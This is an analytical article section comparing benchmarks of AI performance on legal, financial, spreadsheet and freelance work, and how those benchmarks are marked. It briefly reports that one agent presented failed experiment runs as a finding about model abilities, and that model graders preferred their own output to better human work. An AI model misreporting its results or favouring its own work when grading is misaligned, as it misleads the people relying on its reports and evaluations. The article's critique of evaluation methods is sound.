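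Like subject labels, these categories are easy to check but don't identify an ability.

The choice of jobs is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their 206 tasks come from eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including law, finance and chip design. They have an interest in promoting their own benchmark, but the disagreement is mostly about purpose, since GDPval's method suits estimating effects across the economy and theirs suits tracking the strongest models. A firm that handles only tenancy cases would need its own tasks under either method.

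### Marking a memo against a rubric

A memo has no single correct text, so many of these suites grade it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Essential criteria get weights of 8 or more, and criteria describing things a good answer would leave out get negative weights.

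The following rubric is invented but uses their scale and categories. It applies to the earlier example of the tenant whose landlord gave six weeks' notice instead of two months, and who asks whether she has to leave her flat.

| What the marker looks for | Category | Weight | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that a landlord must give two months' notice | Legal accuracy | +10 | Yes |
| The conclusion that six weeks is too short | Application of law to the facts | +10 | Yes |
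| Advice to reply to the landlord in writing | Practical utility | +7 | Yes |
| The court that would hear a dispute | Procedural correctness | +6 | No |
| A question about whether the lease sets a longer period | Handling uncertainty | +4 | No |
| Language that a non-lawyer can follow | Instruction following | +3 | Yes |
| Advice to stop paying rent | Risk and ethical disclosure | −8 | Yes |
| Discussion of the rules on rent increases | Supplemental insight | −2 | No |

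The score is the sum of the weights marked "yes", divided by the sum of all the positive weights:

(10 + 10 + 7 + 3 − 8) / 40 = 0.55

Without the advice to stop paying rent, the memo would score 0.75. A memo that wrongly concluded the tenant's notice was valid would get the same score if it met every other positive criterion, because points for procedure and plain language can make up for the wrong answer. An extra negative criterion for the wrong conclusion would prevent this, but under PRBench's rules experts should not penalise the same mistake twice.

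PRBench's taxonomy applies to the criteria instead of the tasks, so a single memo provides evidence on several categories. Akyürek and colleagues calculate category scores with a different formula, which also counts the marks a response could have lost, so these scores are not on the same scale as PRBench's totals. The memo above would score (22 + 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.64, under this formula.

### PRBench's results and its marker

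For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial questions, with 19,356 criteria in all. The lawyers had law degrees, and each finance expert had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Different experts later reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

The best of 20 models scored 0.51 on finance and 0.50 on law. On the harder half of the questions, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues chose that half by taking the questions on which these same models did worst. The published scores cover only models, so they don't show how a professional would do. A lawyer might score 0.9, or might lose many marks for handling the problem differently from the one who wrote the rubric.

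Some differences between models appear only in the category scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was outside the top four overall but did very well at following instructions. Akyürek and colleagues also used a program to group similar criteria, and found that GPT-5 met 64% of those on advanced corporate and international tax law, while Grok 4 met 16%. Because they searched many groups for large gaps, the gaps they report are probably larger than is typical.

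A language model, o4-mini, did the marking. On 101 tasks, it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level, two experts would disagree on about one criterion in five if half the criteria were met. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they make the score of a single memo quite unreliable. OpenAI makes both o4-mini and GPT-5, one of the leading models. A consistent preference for OpenAI's models would not cancel out, and if it were small, it would not show up in an overall agreement figure.

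### Building a financial model from scratch

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, which has 101 tasks. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, has to build the whole workbook from the figures and instructions it gets. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours.

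All tasks share a list of 129 criteria in 12 categories, such as formulas, error checks and flexibility. Between 105 and 126 of the criteria apply to any given task. The agents don't see the list, but they get a house style guide, as a new employee might.

Unlike PRBench, MBABench-2.0 has a pass rule that prevents good formatting from making up for wrong numbers. Every answer to the task's numerical questions must be correct, and the workbook can fail only a few of the other criteria, including at most one of the most important ones. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16% of the 101 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 24%.

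On the suite's weighted score, however, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its highest effort setting. Returning the original file unchanged would score about 50, because many criteria concern structure and layout.

One task requires a daily forecast of a company's accounts over ten years, a valuation and 130 numerical answers. Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork was the only agent to get all 130 right. It still failed the task because its workbook hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and broke when important inputs changed a lot. Someone who only needed the valuation might reasonably have accepted the workbook.

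Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria and GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109. Poeltl and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on 12 real attempts. It was right 96.4% of the time, wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook met, and missed 11.1% of the real violations. The pass rule tolerates the false alarms, so a perfect workbook has about a 95% chance of passing. The missed violations make the test more lenient than it looks. If a workbook breaks two of the most important criteria, one more than the rule allows, the chance that the marker misses at least one is

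1 − 0.889² = 0.21

To test for bias, the researchers also had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 re-mark 303 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, led Fable 5.1, running in the researchers' own software, by 11.3 points when an OpenAI model did the marking and by 11.6 when Fable 5.1 did. Neither marker noticeably favoured its own developer's model.

Pass rates varied greatly with the software around a model, so they describe the model and software together. Poeltl and colleagues give no human pass rate, arguing that it would depend too much on the modellers' experience and the time allowed. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how many human workbooks would pass. Their reference solutions, with changes where necessary, show that each criterion can be met on its own, which is easier than meeting nearly all of them at once.

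### Comparison with a professional's own work

Each GDPval task comes with a professional's work as a human baseline. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average, and their former employers include the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and the bank Goldman Sachs. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. In the 2025 tests on 220 public tasks, they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the professional's or better, the highest share among seven models.

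The comparisons weren't completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for instance, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and layout raised its win rate by about five points, which suggests that part of the gap with professionals came from presentation.

The 220 public tasks include only five per occupation, far too few to show how a model compares with lawyers or accountants in particular. Adding tasks would take much more expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, and each took over an hour on average, though an expert could rank several models' work in one sitting. They also trained a model to grade the work. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the researchers still recommend human graders.

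The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for clients. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They therefore asked three evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as being at least as good as the freelancer's, and took the majority view.

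In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on

0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%

of them.

Success rates then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with better software around the model than in the original tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the sampling error at 41.3% is about six points either way, which is too small to explain the increase, but better software accounts for some of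 it.

These results provide little evidence about law or finance. The index covers fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and it excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, both of which are part of a lawyer's work.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, including designing charts and planning research, and marked the results by the standards applied to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each in October 2026, which is still a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work.

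In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, once again, none of six models met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

The test is small, however. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had 11 tasks. If the November round also had 11, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about zero to 34 points. All the tasks also come from one research organisation and reflect its preferences in charts.

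Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping tasks that models can already do is a sensible way to find what remains difficult, but it lowers the average score. If Fable 5.1 had earned full marks on one task added to the other 11, its score would have risen from 65% to about 68%.

People did the marking in November, a choice supported by Hong's finding that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. On the spreadsheets, by contrast, the marker checked specific criteria and showed no sign of favouring its own developer's model. Asking a model which of two pieces of work is better may leave more room for bias than asking it to check specific criteria.

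### Why did the project fail?

A rejected project could have failed at any stage, so its overall result is a poor guide to what a developer should fix. In Epoch AI's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. Someone had to read the work to find that mistake, because a category label such as "research" would not have revealed it.

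Across all workbooks with wrong numbers, Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the failures to misread instructions, 28% to poor professional judgment, 15% to technical problems such as blank answer cells, 11% to errors in building the model, and 2% to a lack of sanity checks. The first two causes made up 85% of the failures among Claude and GPT agents but 52% among the others. Better models seem to have largely stopped making the simpler technical mistakes.

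As with MathBench's errors, the causes are hard to tell apart. Some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month, which the paper classifies as misreading the instructions. A careful accountant would also have noticed that the wage bill had doubled, so the error could equally count as poor judgment or a missing sanity check. Rerunning the task with a clearer statement of the pay schedule would test whether the wording caused the error.

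### Do economic benchmarks measure something new?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks of this kind measure anything beyond the general factor found in other tests. Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks count as economic: GDPval and tests of banking workflows, software tool use and command-line work. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

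The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks have a factor of their own. To allow for newer models' general advantage, Zhu first predicted each benchmark's scores from the models' release dates and kept only the part the dates didn't explain. The test required all four economic benchmarks to load strongly on the same factor, and more strongly on it than on any other.

To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the variance each one explained with the amount expected from random data of the same size. Before the adjustment for dates, the largest factor explained as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks would contribute, out of twelve, and its random threshold was 1.79. The next factor explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only the largest factor exceeded its threshold, both before and after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor.

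When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a general-knowledge test loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is a doubtful name for the factor.

In the predictive test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once using a model's average score and once using its scores on three factors. Zhu fitted each method on four fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth, recalculating the factors each time so that they contained no information from the predicted fifth.

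| Prediction from | Share of variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |

The improvement is small, but the 95% interval excludes zero. One passage of the paper gives the first factor alone as the baseline, but the reported results use the average score, which is much harder to beat. The advantage held for the two linear methods, which also gave the most accurate predictions, and reversed for two methods that use decision trees.

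Zhu presents this as a disagreement between the tests, partly because their criteria differ. With only 96 configurations, a new factor has to explain a lot of shared variance to pass the random threshold, while the other test requires only a slight but consistent gain in prediction.

They also address different questions. Suppose a memo-writing benchmark depends mostly on general ability and a little on handling long documents, which a reading benchmark also measures. Scores for those two abilities would predict memo writing better than a single average would, yet memo writing would have no factor of its own. Zhu's results are consistent with this. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones, so the extra structure isn't specifically economic.

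Zhu recommends that designers who claim to measure something new run both tests. In Zhu's view, a benchmark that passes both measures a new construct, while one that passes only the predictive test shares its extra structure with existing benchmarks. A benchmark that passes neither mostly measures general progress over time.

A benchmark that others predict well adds less information, so even passing the predictive test is odd evidence of novelty. The 19% of variance that three factors left unexplained could be measurement error or something that only the economic benchmarks capture. Zhu acknowledges that the test can't settle this, and that removing all four economic benchmarks at once would have been stricter. When Zhu removed one, the other three stayed in, along with a second, harder version of the typed-commands test.

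Release date alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. A buyer who compares a new model with one from the previous year will therefore see a gap on almost any benchmark, and would learn more by comparing models of about the same age. To show that an economic benchmark tells that buyer something other benchmarks don't, researchers would need data other than benchmark scores. They could record how many hours lawyers spend correcting each model's memos, then check whether GDPval predicts those hours better than the average of the other benchmarks.
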